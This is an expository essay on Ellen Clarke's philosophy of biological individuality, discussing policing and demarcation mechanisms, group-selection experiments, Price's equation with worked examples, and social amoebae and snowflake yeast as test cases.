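Sex has a drawback that Clarke does not emphasize. It breaks up combinations of genes, so offspring resemble each parent less than clones would. A plant that does well because of one lucky combination will not reliably pass that combination on. Sex therefore strengthens one of Lewontin's conditions, variation, but can weaken another, inheritance. By Clarke's definition, sex demarcates only where the gain in variation outweighs the loss in inheritance. She evidently thinks it usually does, and Dupré reports that sex is still her central example in *The units of life*.

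Clarke lists several other sources of variation:

- *Mutation* occurs in all living things, though not at a constant rate. Its effect depends on where it happens. A mutation in an egg cell can make a whole animal differ from its rivals, while a mutation in a liver cell makes one part of an animal differ from the rest.
- *Chromosome doubling*, which is common in plants, produces offspring with a different number of chromosomes from their parent. Such a plant often can't produce fertile offspring with its unaltered relatives, so doubling may also keep the new type separate.
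- *Gene transfer between bacteria* gives a cell genes that it did not inherit from its parent cell. This makes the cell different at first, but if the same gene reaches every cell in the population, the difference disappears.
- *Inherited symbionts*, organisms that live in or on a host and pass to its offspring, can make hosts differ even when the hosts' own genes are identical.

Clarke's example of an inherited symbiont is *Buchnera*, a bacterium whose strains can give genetically identical aphids different chances of reproducing. Because mothers pass their strain to their offspring, Clarke classes the bacteria as demarcation mechanisms for the insects. The bacteria also allow selection between aphids within a clone, which makes the clone less of an individual.

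Some biologists treat an animal and all its microbes as one biological individual, called a holobiont. According to Dupré, Clarke's current view excludes most gut bacteria from the evolutionary individual because they are not faithfully inherited. Each generation of animals picks up its own from the environment. On this view, the individual includes mitochondria and may include microbes that regularly pass to the young at birth or through their mother's milk. An elephant may be unable to digest its food without its gut bacteria, but that dependence is not enough to make them part of the evolutionary individual.

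### Does a source of variation draw a boundary?

In ordinary English, to demarcate something is to mark where it ends. A cell wall does this, and so does an immune reaction that keeps two neighbouring colonies from fusing. Mutation does not, since learning that one has occurred somewhere in an aspen grove doesn't help a biologist tell where one aspen ends and the next begins. Gene transfer between bacteria even moves material across a boundary.

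Identical twins show that a physical boundary can exist without a genetic difference produced by sex. The twins are as physically separate as any two people, but they grew from one fertilised egg. Sex therefore made them genetically different from everyone else but not from each other, so the strict sexual view counts them as two halves of a single individual.

Creating variation is different from sorting it. A hundred cells, half fast-growing and half slow-growing, can be divided into ten clumps of ten in different ways. If every clump contains five of each kind, all the variation is within clumps. If five clumps contain only fast cells and five only slow ones, all the variation is between clumps. The cells are the same in both cases. Mutation may have created the two kinds of cell, but whether selection could act on clumps depended on how the cells were sorted.

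Clarke's definition covers both jobs because either can increase selection between wholes, which is consistent with defining mechanisms by their effects. But the word "demarcation" suits sorting much better, and a reader who takes it literally will be puzzled to find mutation on the list. Dupré's description of demarcation mechanisms as those that "establish the separation" of competing individuals has the same problem.

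### How groups begin

Population geneticists have studied sorting by asking where the founders of a new group come from. Slatkin and Wade (1978), in *Group selection on a quantitative character*, compared two possibilities in a mathematical model of a trait that varies by degree. In the *migrant pool*, every existing population contributes individuals to a common pool, and the founders of each new population are a random sample from it. In the *propagule pool*, all the founders of a new population come from one parent population. Populations in the model stayed much more different from one another with the propagule pool.

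A simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Suppose there are very many groups and two types of individual, equally common overall. Each new group starts with ten individuals and grows without changing its proportions. Let V be the variance between groups in the proportion of one type. V is zero when all groups have the same mix and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when every group contains only one type.

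With a migrant pool, the only differences between new groups come from the luck of drawing ten founders, so V is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.025 in every round. With propagules, each new group starts from its parent's proportions and adds its own luck to them. If every group founds one new group, the next round's variance is

V′ = (1 − 1/10)V + 0.025.

Starting from groups with identical mixes, the results are:

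| Rounds of founding | Variance between groups, migrant pool | Variance between groups, propagules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.163 |

After ten rounds, groups founded by propagules have more than six times as much variance between them as groups founded from a migrant pool. Each also has a single parent group to resemble, which migrant-pool groups lack. A successful group can add more of its members to a migrant pool, but no particular new group inherits its make-up. Founding each group from a single parent group therefore supports both variation and inheritance at the group level.

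This bears on an old dispute about whether selection between groups can achieve much. Goodnight (2005) notes in *Multilevel selection* that early models of group selection assumed a migrant pool. Experimenters who used propagules found larger effects than those models would suggest.

#### Selecting whole populations of beetles

In an early experiment of this kind, Michael Wade kept separate populations of flour beetles and selected among them every 37 days (*Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, 1976). In one treatment he favoured the populations with the most adults, and in another those with the fewest. A control series showed what selection among individual beetles did by itself. The selected populations responded within three or four generations and at times differed from the controls by more than 200%. Selection among individual beetles tended to reduce numbers,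 so it worked against selection for large populations and reinforced selection for small ones.

Goodnight gives two leading explanations for the strong response. One is that Wade founded his new populations from propagules. The other is that population size in these beetles depends partly on how they affect one another. Selection among populations can preserve combinations of beetles that do well together, which selection among individuals can't easily act on.

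Goodnight's own experiment from 1985 separated the two levels of selection more fully. He grew *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small flowering plant, in populations of 16 and measured leaf area. He combined three rules for selecting populations with three rules for selecting individuals, which gave nine treatments of nine populations each. In each treatment, three populations founded the next generation: those with the largest average leaf area, those with the smallest, or three chosen at random. Within each of these populations, he chose eight plants as parents, also for large leaves, for small leaves or at random. Each selected population founded three new ones, so every new population had a single parent population.

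Goodnight could therefore see the effect of selecting populations even when selection on individual plants changed leaf area in the same direction. His populations responded to group selection, as did those in all the other laboratory studies he lists, twelve in total including his own and Wade's. In most of these studies the experimenter decided which groups would reproduce, so they are poor evidence of how often selection among groups happens in nature. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that Clarke needs, that groups can have heritable differences for selection to act on when something keeps the groups apart.

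#### When the differences run out

Founding each group from a single parent group does not preserve differences between groups forever. *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* (Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) tested several founding methods in computer simulations. Each simulation began with 21 microbial communities of four species each, drawn from a set of 15. The researchers scored every community on how well it broke down ten toxic compounds, used the best seven to found the next 21, and repeated this for 50 rounds.

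Under both of the older methods, selection quickly made the communities alike and so removed the variation it depended on. Over 50 rounds, the best community's score changed by an average of −0.03 with propagules and −0.12 with a migrant pool. Differences built up in the calculation above, where every group left one successor, but in these simulations seven communities supplied all the successors. Under the propagule method, no community could gain a species that its parent lacked.

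Vessman and colleagues' own method separated the successful communities into their species and rebuilt them. In each round, five communities chosen at random gained a species and five lost one. This kept the communities more varied, and the best score rose by an average of 0.22. They took the idea from genetic algorithms, computer programs that recombine parts of good solutions, as sexual reproduction recombines genes. They warn that the parallel is inexact, because the species they moved also evolve and interact. The result still supports Clarke's decision to count sources of variation as demarcation mechanisms, because keeping groups apart preserved too little variation in these simulations, and swapping species between them helped to replace what was lost.

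### Ecosystems and Gaia

Clarke says that ecosystems and Gaia, the entire biosphere considered as one living thing, might qualify as organisms if policing were the only requirement. She thinks both would probably fail the demarcation requirement, because nothing about them guarantees that they belong to a population of many members that multiply and pass on their differences. A forest can spread, but it doesn't obviously produce new forests that resemble it more than they resemble other forests nearby.

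Experimenters can supply what is missing. In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson, a long-standing advocate of group selection, describes an experiment he ran with William Swenson. They grew *Arabidopsis* in pots of sterilised soil, adding six grams of living soil from a single well-mixed source so that the pots began with almost identical microbes. The pots soon diverged, and only some developed a visible mat of algae. They then used soil from under the largest plants to start new pots in one line, and soil from under the smallest plants to start new pots in another. Over several rounds the two lines became increasingly different, which suggests that the pots had passed on differences in their whole communities of microbes.

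Other results have been more modest. In *Enhancing phosphate-solubilising microbial communities through artificial selection*, lines selected for releasing phosphate did better than lines propagated at random but did not differ significantly from their parent communities. Inheritance is a particular weakness. When Vessman and colleagues stopped rebuilding their best simulated communities and only grew and diluted them for 25 more rounds, the average score fell by 0.21, almost all of the earlier gain. The communities had resembled their parents largely because the researchers restarted them with equal numbers of each species every time.

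An ecosystem in a pot or a test tube can thus take part in selection, at least while somebody divides it, copies it and keeps it apart from the others. Clarke's "probably" seems right for wild ecosystems, which may vary in how far natural processes divide, copy and separate them. The case against Gaia is stronger, because there is only one known biosphere and it has neither offspring nor rivals. Selection could not act on it as a whole, however well it controlled conflict among its parts.

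## The combined definition and how to measure degrees of individuality

To exclude cases such as Gaia and the muscle cell, Clarke requires both policing and demarcation. She calls a mechanism of either kind an *individuating mechanism*, and in 2013 she defined biological individuals as "all and only those objects that possess both kinds of individuating mechanism". By this definition, a clone or a colony with both kinds is an individual, and something that looks like a single animal is not one if it lacks either kind.

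Clarke's 2016 definition concentrates on what the mechanisms achieve. It defines an evolutionary individual as a collection of living parts that has some capacity to respond to selection between such collections, and has this capacity because of individuating mechanisms. The phrase "living parts" restricts the definition to collectives, so it does not cover simples. The word "some" allows for degrees. But the new wording does not say that both kinds of mechanism are necessary, so a collection with good demarcation and no policing might satisfy it. Clarke (2020), in *Is evolution fundamental when it comes to defining biological ontology?*, repeats the definition and notes that the two kinds are together sufficient, which leaves open whether one alone could be enough.

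Clarke applies the definition to *Medicago*, a genus of plants that house nitrogen-fixing bacteria in their roots. The plant supplies carbon and the bacteria supply nitrogen, and both do much better together than apart. The plant also cuts supplies to root nodules that fix too little nitrogen. But the bacteria spread through the soil while the seeds travel above ground, so a seedling usually picks up different strains from those its parent had. If one plant and one strain do unusually well together, their offspring will rarely inherit the combination. Selection therefore can't easily favour good pairs, though it can still favour good plants and good bacteria separately, so Clarke counts the plant and each bacterial cell as separate individuals.

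### Capacity rather than present or past selection

Clarke objects to a definition that might seem simpler, on which something is an individual to the extent that selection is now acting on things of its kind. If every dog in a population happened to have the same number of puppies this year, there would be no selection among the dogs, so none of them would be an individual until a year when those numbers differed. Clarke argues that individuality would then come and go between generations and depend on population size, the environment and chance, when it ought to depend on the dog itself.

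Other biologists and philosophers judge individuality by past selection. Complex organs are products of selection, so an animal that has them must have ancestors that underwent selection as wholes. Altruism within a group is also evidence that the group underwent selection as a whole, because selection within groups works against altruism. Clarke also puts Queller and Strassmann's definition in this class, although they do not present it that way. Their definition requires cooperation, and biologists usually call a trait cooperative only if it evolved because it benefited others.

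A definition based on history applies throughout an animal's life, and it explains why so many organisms are complex and well integrated. But past selection doesn't guarantee that selection will continue. The ancestors of mitochondria had a history of selection, yet mitochondria are now parts of cells. A biologist who wants to predict evolution needs to know what effects selection can still have.

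Clarke therefore chooses capacity, but nobody can observe a capacity that is not in use, so she looks for the mechanisms instead. If an animal separates its germ cells from its body cells, biologists can infer that its liver cells will not found lineages of their own, without waiting to see whether any do. Clarke acknowledges that they still need some cases of actual selection to establish that a given structure has this effect, so present selection is evidence for her account even though it isn't part of the definition.

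### The sterile mule

A biological individual must have the capacity to evolve by natural selection. The familiar structures are only a sign of this capacity, and an organism can have them without it. A mule, the offspring of a donkey and a horse, develops from a single cell, has separate germ cells and body cells, and has a complex immune system. Mules seek out mates and can have sex, but apart from a few recorded exceptions, they don't have offspring. Clarke concludes that the mule's mechanisms do not give it the capacity to evolve by natural selection.

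Multiple realizability means that different structures can play the same role, but the same structure may also play a role in a horse that it does not play in a mule. The mule's body still polices its cells well enough, but there is no population of mules whose differences pass to later mules. The mule resembles a muscle cell in this respect, except that no larger organism has suppressed the mule's reproduction.

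This result is awkward because a mule is plainly one animal, and mules are easy to count. Clarke can reply that she is defining the unit that matters for evolution, and that predicting how mules will evolve doesn't require counting them.

A neutered dog is a harder case for Clarke. Like a mule, it can't reproduce, so if the capacity must belong to each animal, neutering a dog would end its individuality. She suggests a way out when she says that the relevant facts concern how a lineage of the unit would respond to selection, and that biologists could measure several organisms to find the degree of individuality typical of their type. If the capacity belongs to the type, a neutered dog qualifies and a mule doesn't, because dogs can generally breed and mules generally can't. But a dog's individuality then depends partly on other dogs, which fits poorly with her complaint that present selection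 is not intrinsic to the unit.

### Separating the two levels of selection

The 2016 definition determines whether a collective has some capacity for selection, but not how much. To estimate this capacity, Clarke proposes measuring the selection that actually occurs at each level. She compares this to estimating an animal's fitness by counting its offspring. Luck can make any single measurement misleading, so she recommends taking several.

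She prefers to use the multilevel version of Price's equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1972. It uses *covariance*, a measure of how two quantities vary together. Covariance is calculated by multiplying each item's deviation from the average in one quantity by its deviation in the other, then averaging the products. If members with more of a trait tend to have more offspring, the covariance between the trait and fitness is positive and the trait spreads.

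Let z be a member's value for some trait and w its fitness, here its number of offspring. Let Z and W be the averages of z and w in its collective. If the collectives are the same size, the offspring are exact copies of their parents and the generations do not overlap, then

average fitness × change in the average trait = Cov(W, Z) + average of Cov(w, z) within each collective.

The first term on the right measures selection between collectives, and the second measures selection within them. In this version, a collective's fitness is the average fitness of its members, whether or not it produces new collectives.

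Consider two collectives of ten members each. One contains eight altruists and the other contains two. Every member's fitness is

w = 2 + 5p − z,

where p is the proportion of altruists in its collective, and z is 1 for an altruist and 0 for anyone else. Everybody benefits from living among altruists, but being one costs an offspring.

| | Collective with 8 altruists | Collective with 2 altruists | Both together |
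|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Offspring per member, on average | 5.2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Altruists before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Altruists after | 77% | 14% | 55% |

Altruists become rarer in both collectives and more common overall, because the collective with more of them has nearly twice as many offspring. Price's equation separates the two effects:

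- *Selection between collectives:* The proportions of altruists, 0.8 and 0.2, are each 0.3 from the overall average of 0.5. The average fitnesses, 5.2 and 2.8, are each 1.2 from the overall average of 4. The collective with more altruists is above average in both respects and the other is below average in both, so each product is 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, and so is the covariance.
- *Selection within collectives:* An altruist has one offspring fewer than a non-altruist in the same collective, so the covariance is minus the variance of z. In both collectives this variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so selection within them is −0.16.

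The sum is 0.20. Dividing it by the average fitness of 4 gives 0.05, which is the rise from 50% to 55%.

Clarke takes the proportion of all selection that occurs between collectives as a measure of their individuality. This *between-collective share* is

|between| / (|between| + |within|) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69.

The vertical bars mean that minus signs are ignored. Without them, the result here would be 0.36/0.20, or 1.8, which is too large to be a proportion, and whenever the two kinds of selection cancelled out exactly, the denominator would be zero and the proportion undefined, even though selection was acting at both levels.

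The share runs from 0, when all selection is among the members, to 1, when it is all among the collectives. When the two levels oppose each other, as they do here, altruism spreads if the share is above 0.5, because selection between collectives is then stronger, and declines if the share is below 0.5. Some theorists therefore call a collective an individual once the share exceeds 0.5. Gardner and Grafen's stricter standard would exclude these two collectives, but on Clarke's continuous scale they have a fairly high degree of individuality with respect to altruism.

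#### What a single number is for

Biologists have tried other ways of measuring how far a lineage has moved towards multicellular life. Clarke reports that genome size did not correlate with multicellularity as some had hoped, that there is no agreed way to measure the complexity of gene networks, and that biologists who count cell types disagree about what a cell type is. None of these measures would help with insect colonies, which did not evolve by sticking cells together. Selection is common to all the transitions, so a measure based on it could let biologists ask which way of sticking cells together increased individuality most, or compare the origin of animals with the origin of complex cells.

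Other theorists also use scales based on selection. Michod describes a transition as a decline in the parts' fitness, which reaches zero when the transition is complete. Queller and Strassmann use two dimensions, cooperation and conflict, while Godfrey-Smith uses three: the bottleneck, the division between germ and body cells, and the integration of the whole. Using several dimensions preserves more information than using a single number. The between-collective share, for example, is a ratio, so it would stay the same if selection at both levels were ten times weaker.

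Clarke admits that the share also has limits. Price's equation normally applies to members of one species, and it is hard to compare the offspring of an aphid with those of the bacteria inside it. For such partnerships, she suggests measuring how closely the partners' reproduction is synchronised or how strongly their fitnesses correlate. The equation also needs distinct groups, which may not exist if every animal interacts with its neighbours and they interact with theirs.

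Critics reject Price's equation as a measure of selection for other reasons, and Clarke invites them to use a different measure, though she does not think every substitute would work. Comparing genetic variance at the two levels, for example, would overlook inherited bacteria and count differences among sterile workers that selection can't act on. She accepts that her approach needs some measure of how much selection acts at each level, because without one it would make no sense to say that selection had shifted from members to collectives.

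### Giraffes sorted on paper

The most serious problem with the share is that it depends on how someone has divided the population into collectives. The biologist George Williams distinguished a fleet herd of deer from a herd of fleet deer. A herd may outrun its rivals only because each deer in it is fast, in which case selection is acting on individual deer. Clarke develops the problem with a population of giraffes that mingle freely. Tall giraffes reach more leaves and so have more calves than short ones. A biologist then divides the population on paper into a tall herd and a short herd.

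Suppose there are ten tall giraffes with three calves each and ten short ones with one each. Score height as 1 for tall and 0 for short. The outcome depends entirely on the biologist's list:

| How the biologist sorts the giraffes | Selection between herds | Selection within herds | Between-collective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the tall in one herd, all the short in the other | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
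| Five tall and five short in each herd | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The giraffes and their calves are the same in both rows, but the first list makes two imaginary herds look like perfect individuals and the giraffes look like mere parts. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls such results *cross-level by-products*, because selection at one level produces a correlation at another.

One possible remedy is *contextual analysis*, a statistical method that estimates how much a group's character affects its members' fitness after controlling for each member's own character. Clarke sets it aside because it can detect group selection even when the groups don't differ from one another. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson suggest counting as a group only those animals that affect one another's fitness with respect to the trait. If predators chose which herd to attack by its average height, a short giraffe would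 benefit from tall companions, so the herds would be real groups with respect to height.

Clarke thinks this is close but too broad. Suppose a short giraffe is safer while it stands beside a tall one, and the giraffes wander about all day. Each giraffe affects whichever neighbours it has at the time, so each has its own set of partners. These sets overlap, but none forms a separate herd.

Clarke's solution is to count a correlation between the traits and fitness of collectives as selection between them only when individuating mechanisms maintain the correlation. The imaginary herds do not qualify, because they exist only as a list on paper and no such mechanism is at work. The members of a collective need not affect one another directly, since a mechanism can act on all of them at once. A honeybee worker can belong to the same individual as a nestmate whose eggs she never eats, as long as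 some worker will eat them. Clarke also imagines a hormone that makes the giraffes in a herd stay together. Tall giraffes could not then escape the disadvantage of having short companions, and she would have no objection to calling the result group selection.

#### Testing the reply

A fenced herd is a useful first test of the definition. If a keeper fences the tall giraffes off from the short ones, something real now maintains the grouping. But if a short calf were born in the tall herd, it would reach fewer leaves and have fewer calves than its companions, so selection within the herd would resume. The fence has kept variation out for the moment without removing the herd's capacity for internal selection. Clarke made the same point against clonality, and her definition gives the right result for the fenced herd.

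A different mechanism is harder for Clarke's definitions to handle. Suppose giraffes inherit a preference for company of their own height, and herds split in two when they grow too large. A short calf born among tall giraffes leaves to join a short herd. The preference keeps each herd uniform, which suppresses selection within it, and keeps the herds different, which allows selection between them. New herds resemble the herds they came from. By Clarke's definitions the preference both polices and demarcates, and the between-herd share is 1. Yet each giraffe still eats whatever its own neck allows it to reach, and would do exactly as well in any other herd. The herd therefore looks like Williams's herd of fleet deer, a collection of individually adapted animals rather than a group adapted as a whole.

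Clarke could exclude the case by requiring the herd's average height to affect its members, as it does in her hormone example. That would bring back part of the interaction requirement she meant to relax, since she says it doesn't matter why fitnesses are correlated as long as the correlation is not a temporary fluke. She could instead accept these herds as individuals with respect to height. Counting herds would correctly predict the spread of tallness, but so would counting giraffes. Her reply therefore rules out groups that exist only on paper, but it does not fully separate selection on real groups from selection on their members.

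### Individuality with respect to a trait

Price's equation measures selection on one trait at a time. The collectives in the altruism example have a share of 0.69 for altruism, but the share would be 0 for a trait that was equally common in both collectives and helped its bearers to outbreed their neighbours. It seems odd that the same collective could be an individual for one trait but not for another. Wilson observed that a bird eats, flies and fights as a unit. According to Prieto's *Individuality and Selection Redux*, Clarke's 2025 book concedes that people don't talk about organisms trait by trait, since nobody says that finches are "organismal for beak depth".

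Clarke replies that the mechanisms reduce the problem, because a mechanism that prevents members from competing over one trait will often prevent them from competing over others. Germ-soma separation and worker policing, for example, both suppress competition regardless of the trait.

Other mechanisms are narrower. The RNA molecules that silence transposons control only one kind of conflict within a genome, and one-parent inheritance of mitochondria controls another. A vertebrate has so many mechanisms, some of them very general, that the choice of trait will seldom matter. In a loose clump of cells with a single weak mechanism it could matter a good deal. (The mechanisms may also disagree about which parts belong to the whole, which is a separate difficulty.)

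Prieto argues that the problem therefore remains. Okasha proposes that biologists treat something as an agent only if all its evolved traits serve a single overall goal. Prieto points out that Clarke's individuals need not meet this standard, because their mechanisms may be just strong enough to allow some selection between collectives while the members continue to compete. This is true, but it counts against Clarke only if every individual has to be as unified as a bird. She intends her scale to include collectives at the start of a transition, where selection has probably shifted further for some traits than for others.

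### The "Goldilocks" individual

In *The units of life*, Clarke rewords the definition again. As Prieto quotes it, an evolutionary individual is now a unit of living matter, whereas in 2016 it was a collection of living parts. It must be able to form lineages or populations that can evolve by natural selection, and individuating mechanisms must still give it this ability.

Dupré explains that Clarke's ideal, the "Goldilocks" individual, has perfect policing and perfect demarcation, and that sexually reproducing animals sometimes come close to it. Most living things fall short in one respect or the other. A share of 1 would not be enough to identify a Goldilocks individual, because policing alone could produce that share by removing all selection among the parts, even if there was hardly any selection between the wholes.

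There can also be individuals at more than one level when the ideal is not fully met. Clarke calls an individual *exclusive* if it has the capacity for selection only at its own level. When that capacity is divided between levels, an individual can also be part of a larger individual, or a group. For example, a summer aphid is an individual insect and, to some extent, part of an individual clone.

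#### Can things that come in degrees be counted?

Dupré objects that Clarke treats evolutionary individuals as a *substance kind*, a kind that a thing belongs to for as long as it exists. A dog, for example, is a dog for its whole life. We use such kinds partly to count things, and he thinks they do not readily allow for degrees. If biologists can choose when the aspen grove Pando stopped being one individual and became many, counting it achieves little. The objection challenges Clarke's own claim that her concept lets biologists answer questions about how many individuals there are.

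Clarke has a reasonable answer as far as prediction is concerned. Biologists choose only how large an error they can tolerate, and the amount of selection among Pando's parts then determines whether they can safely treat the grove as one individual. Clarke noted in 2013 that leaving out units with a weak capacity for selection causes smaller errors than leaving out units with a strong capacity. Two biologists with different tolerances might reach different counts, much as two surveyors might round a distance differently.

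The answer works less well for questions about existence. On Clarke's view, Pando stops existing when it stops belonging to the kind, and when that happens should not depend on how much error a biologist will accept. Dupré would avoid the difficulty by treating organisms as processes, which can split, merge and have indefinite boundaries. He compares them to rivers, whose tributaries nobody can count exactly without first deciding how large an inflow must be to qualify. Clarke regards the language of substances as optional, so she could adopt the language of processes without giving up her mechanisms or her measure. But the comparison with rivers also shows that biologists who thought in terms of processes would still have to choose a threshold before they could count anything.

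Clarke might instead say that the degrees apply to how closely something resembles a paradigm individual, not to whether it exists. Prieto reports that Clarke takes this view in her 2025 book, where she denies that being an individual thing comes in degrees. A wolf and a pack of wolves are both individual things, and differ only in how closely they resemble the paradigm. Prieto disagrees, because Clarke explains being an individual thing in terms of unity, identity and autonomy, and he argues that if these come in degrees, individuality must too. The inference isn't quite secure, because a yes-or-no status can depend on something that varies by degree, as passing an exam depends on a mark. But an exam has a pass mark, and Clarke says her concept isn't equipped to set a comparable threshold for Pando.

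## Bottlenecks, boundaries and immune systems: mechanisms that can do both

Horses and summer aphids both begin life as a single cell. Clarke classes this bottleneck as a policing mechanism, because a body that grows from one cell contains few genetic differences for selection to act on. According to Dupré, Clarke's 2025 book still uses it as the standard example of policing. But Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), who experiment on simple multicellular organisms, argue in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* that growing from one cell makes cells less able to evolve by natural selection and makes the group able to do so. In Clarke's terms, the bottleneck would then be a demarcation mechanism too.

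One mechanism can police and demarcate at the same time, as Sterner (2015) points out in *Pathways to pluralism about biological individuality*. Clarke's definitions allow this, and her own example of a mutation that makes cells sticky does both. Whether such cases undermine the distinction depends partly on how the two effects are related.

### Counting the founders

Suppose a very large pool contains cells of two types, A and B, and a proportion p are A. Each new collective starts with n cells drawn at random from the pool and grows without changing its proportions of A and B. If each A cell scores 1 and each B cell scores 0, the variance of the scores in the whole pool is p(1 − p).

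A collective's proportion of A is the average score of its n founders. Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, so the expected variance between collectives is

p(1 − p)/n.

Random drawing doesn't change the expected proportion of A overall, so with very many collectives the total variance is still p(1 − p). Whatever does not lie between collectives must lie within them, so the expected variance within collectives is

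p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n).

If the two types are equally common, p is 0.5 and the results are:

| Founders per collective | Variance between collectives | Variance within collectives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

With two founders, a quarter of the collectives start with two A cells, a quarter with two B cells and half with one of each. Only the mixed collectives have any variance within them. Each has a variance of 0.25, so the average over all the collectives is 0.125.

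Reducing the number of founders from ten to one therefore removes all the variance within collectives and multiplies the variance between them by ten. The bottleneck looks like policing if we consider the last column alone, or demarcation if we consider the middle column alone.

When each collective has n founders, 1/n of the variance lies between collectives. This fraction is also a member's average relatedness to its group, counting itself. In Frank's model without policing, selfishness settles at one minus this relatedness, so it would be 0 with one founder, 0.5 with two and 0.9 with ten.

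A single founder also makes differences between collectives more heritable, because each new collective has only one parent to resemble, as when propagules found new groups.

#### A single clonal stock

If every cell in the pool is A, then p is 1 and both variances are zero, however many founders there are. A bottleneck can only sort variation that already exists. An aphid clone is nearly this uniform early in the summer.

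The bottleneck still matters in such a clone because new mutations will eventually create genetic differences for it to sort. Selection may also act on non-genetic differences. *Stochastic phenotypic switching arises in response to directional selection* (2025) describes genetically identical multicellular yeast that repeatedly became smaller when experimenters selected for traits like those of its ancestor. The researchers attribute this response to temporary, non-genetic differences.

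#### What later mutation does

A body that starts as a single cell becomes genetically varied as its cells mutate. Suppose the founder is a B cell and one of its descendants mutates to A when the body has four cells. If all the cells keep dividing at the same rate, a quarter of the adult's cells will be A, and the variance within the body will be 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the mutation happens at the 1,024-cell stage, the variance will be only about 0.001. Early mutations therefore allow much more competition within the body, but they can occur in far fewer cells.

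Now suppose that any cell in the adult can found an offspring. After the early mutation, a quarter of the offspring will start as A and the rest as B, so the whole variance of 0.1875 moves from within one body to between bodies. The next bottleneck will do the same with the variance from any mutations that arise in those offspring.

Sterner writes that single-cell bottlenecks erase the history of competition among the parts in the previous generation. They do remove the mixture of cells inside each body, but the outcome of the competition carries over to the offspring. If the A cells divide faster and make up half the adult by the time it reproduces, half the offspring will be A instead of a quarter. In animals with germ-soma separation, however, most mutant cells cannot found offspring.

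### Amoebae without a bottleneck

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* shows what can happen when a multicellular body forms from many founders. The amoebae usually live alone in the soil and eat bacteria. When they starve, thousands gather and form a fruiting body, a stalk with a ball of spores on top. About 80% of the cells become spores, and the other 20% die to make the stalk, which helps the spores disperse. A strain *cheats* if it contributes more than its fair share of the spores and less than its fair share of the stalk.

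In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and colleagues published an experiment that kept relatedness low in these groups. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues describe the design in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (2023). The researchers started 24 lines from a single laboratory strain, so there was almost no genetic variation at first. In each round they spread a million spores on a plate, let them hatch, feed and form fruiting bodies, then collected the new spores and mixed them thoroughly. They repeated this for 31 rounds, or about 290 generations. Because of the mixing, a cell with a new mutation was usually among cells that lacked it.

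At the end, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when the two were mixed. On average, 31% of the clones from the evolved lines could no longer form a fruiting body on their own, and in one line 69% could not. Such clones can make spores only by joining amoebae that still build stalks. Spore production fell rapidly as the share of these clones in a mixture rose.

These mutants would do badly if each fruiting body grew from one spore, because a body founded by a mutant would contain no cells it could exploit. Under thorough mixing, mutants rarely faced that problem. Most of the variation from mutation lay within groups, where selection favoured cheats, and little lay between groups, where selection would have acted against them.

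#### Was cheating the cause?

Walker and colleagues tested whether amoebae lose the ability to form fruiting bodies over time for reasons other than cheating. They grew lines from three wild strains, again keeping the cells well mixed, and moved them to new plates every 48 hours for 30 rounds, before fruiting bodies could form, so cheating brought no advantage. Among about 2,000 clones tested, none had lost fruiting altogether, and about 3% formed misshapen bodies. The comparison isn't perfect, because the original experiment used a laboratory strain, but it makes cheating the most likely explanation for the losses in that experiment. So does the finding that 14 of the original 24 lines had mutations in the same gene, *grlG*, which is hard to attribute to chance.

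Researchers in the 2011 study also estimated how well a single-cell bottleneck would protect cooperation. According to Washington University in St. Louis's *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, they grew 90 further lines for almost a thousand generations, repeatedly restarting each from one randomly chosen amoeba. This allowed harmful mutations to accumulate, yet none of the lines lost the ability to fruit. If about 90,000 generations of growth produced no such mutant, the true rate is probably below one in 30,000 per generation. The researchers calculated that a colony could grow from one cell for at least 100 generations, more than enough to produce a body the size of a blue whale, before cheats became a serious problem.

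This was a calculation about high relatedness. *Does high relatedness promote cheaterfree multicellularity* reports a more direct test, in which researchers controlled how clones of a social amoeba grew and dispersed. Cheating mutants spread when relatedness was low but not when it was high.

Relatedness can change how populations evolve even when cheating isn't the cause. Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, mixed eight wild strains of *Dictyostelium*. A single strain prevailed in all twelve populations at high relatedness, while three strains predominated in all twelve at low relatedness. So not every difference between related and unrelated groups is evidence about policing.

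### Yeast with one founder or many

*Dictyostelium* and the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* both form bodies by gathering cells, without a single-cell bottleneck, and neither has become very complex in hundreds of millions of years. Animals and plants grow from one cell. But Pentz and colleagues warn against drawing a conclusion from this comparison alone. Gathering has evolved more often on land and growth from one cell more often in water, so habitat might explain the difference.

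Yeast offers a way to separate the two explanations. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* (Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that began with ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast. Each day the experimenters kept the cells that sank fastest. Within 60 days, all ten populations had evolved branching clusters, called *snowflake yeast*. Losing a single gene, *ACE2*, is enough to produce these clusters, because daughter cells then stay attached to their mothers. As a cluster grows, tension builds until a link snaps and a branch breaks off to form a new cluster.

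The branch may contain many cells, so the cluster never has to shrink to one cell. But every cell in the branch descends from the cell at its base, so the branch still has a single-cell bottleneck in its ancestry.

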